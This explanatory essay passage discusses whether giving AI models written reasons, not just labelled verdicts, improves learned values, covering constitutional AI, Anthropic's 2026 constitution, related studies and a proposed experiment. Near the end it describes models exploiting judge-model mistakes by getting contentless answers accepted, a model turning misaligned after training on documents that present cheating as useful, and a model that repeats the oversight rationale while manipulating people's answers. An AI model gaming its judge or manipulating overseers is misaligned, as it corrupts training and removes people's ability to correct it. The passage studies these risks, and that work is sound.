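A machine can learn from a written reason about a consideration that never affected any label. Suppose Anna adds a note to her photographs explaining that a smile doesn't count if someone caused it with a drug. If Ben is 100 times less likely than Anna to write such a note, the note raises the odds in favour of Anna's values from 3:1 to 300:1.

This answers the exact part of the third premise, but the words in the note also have boundaries that a machine must learn. Coffee, for example, is a drug, but most people don't object to the smile it produces. A machine in 2008 would have needed more examples or definitions to learn what Anna meant. A language model has already learned a great deal about coffee, consent and why people object to being drugged, so a short explanation can convey much more to it.

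Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI* in 2022. A language model answers harmful requests, criticises and rewrites each answer according to a written principle, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the less harmful answer from each pair. People still judge which answers are helpful, and both sets of judgements are used to train a reward model.

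Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes a document that replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should behave in certain ways. The document keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations should help most in cases the writers didn't foresee, where a reason may apply even if no rule does.

Some published evidence indirectly supports this. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the largest models could learn fairly harmless behaviour from a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, though more detailed lists of principles gave finer control. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that models behaved better on unfamiliar kinds of request after being taught the text of safety rules and trained to reason about it before answering. Neither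 result isolates the effect of giving reasons. Jose and Stastny's experiment is a reason for caution, because documents presenting cheating as useful changed what a model said about cheating but didn't stop it from becoming misaligned.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same verdicts and give only one of them the reasons. Researchers could then test both on cases where the reason and the surface pattern lead to different verdicts, such as someone secretly adding a harmless drug to the water supply. They would need to check both what the models say and what they do when acting as agents.

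Constitutional AI also uses a model instead of a person to answer Yudkowsky's question, by interpreting a principle that people have already written. The system being trained can't alter that principle or manipulate a human rater, but it may learn to exploit the judge model's mistakes, as some models did when judges accepted answers with no content.

The 2026 constitution is meant to address manipulation through the model's values. It tells Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. A model guided by this reason would leave people free to say "no" even when it could get them to say "yes". But a model could also learn only to repeat the reason, and still manipulate people's answers while giving the same explanation.
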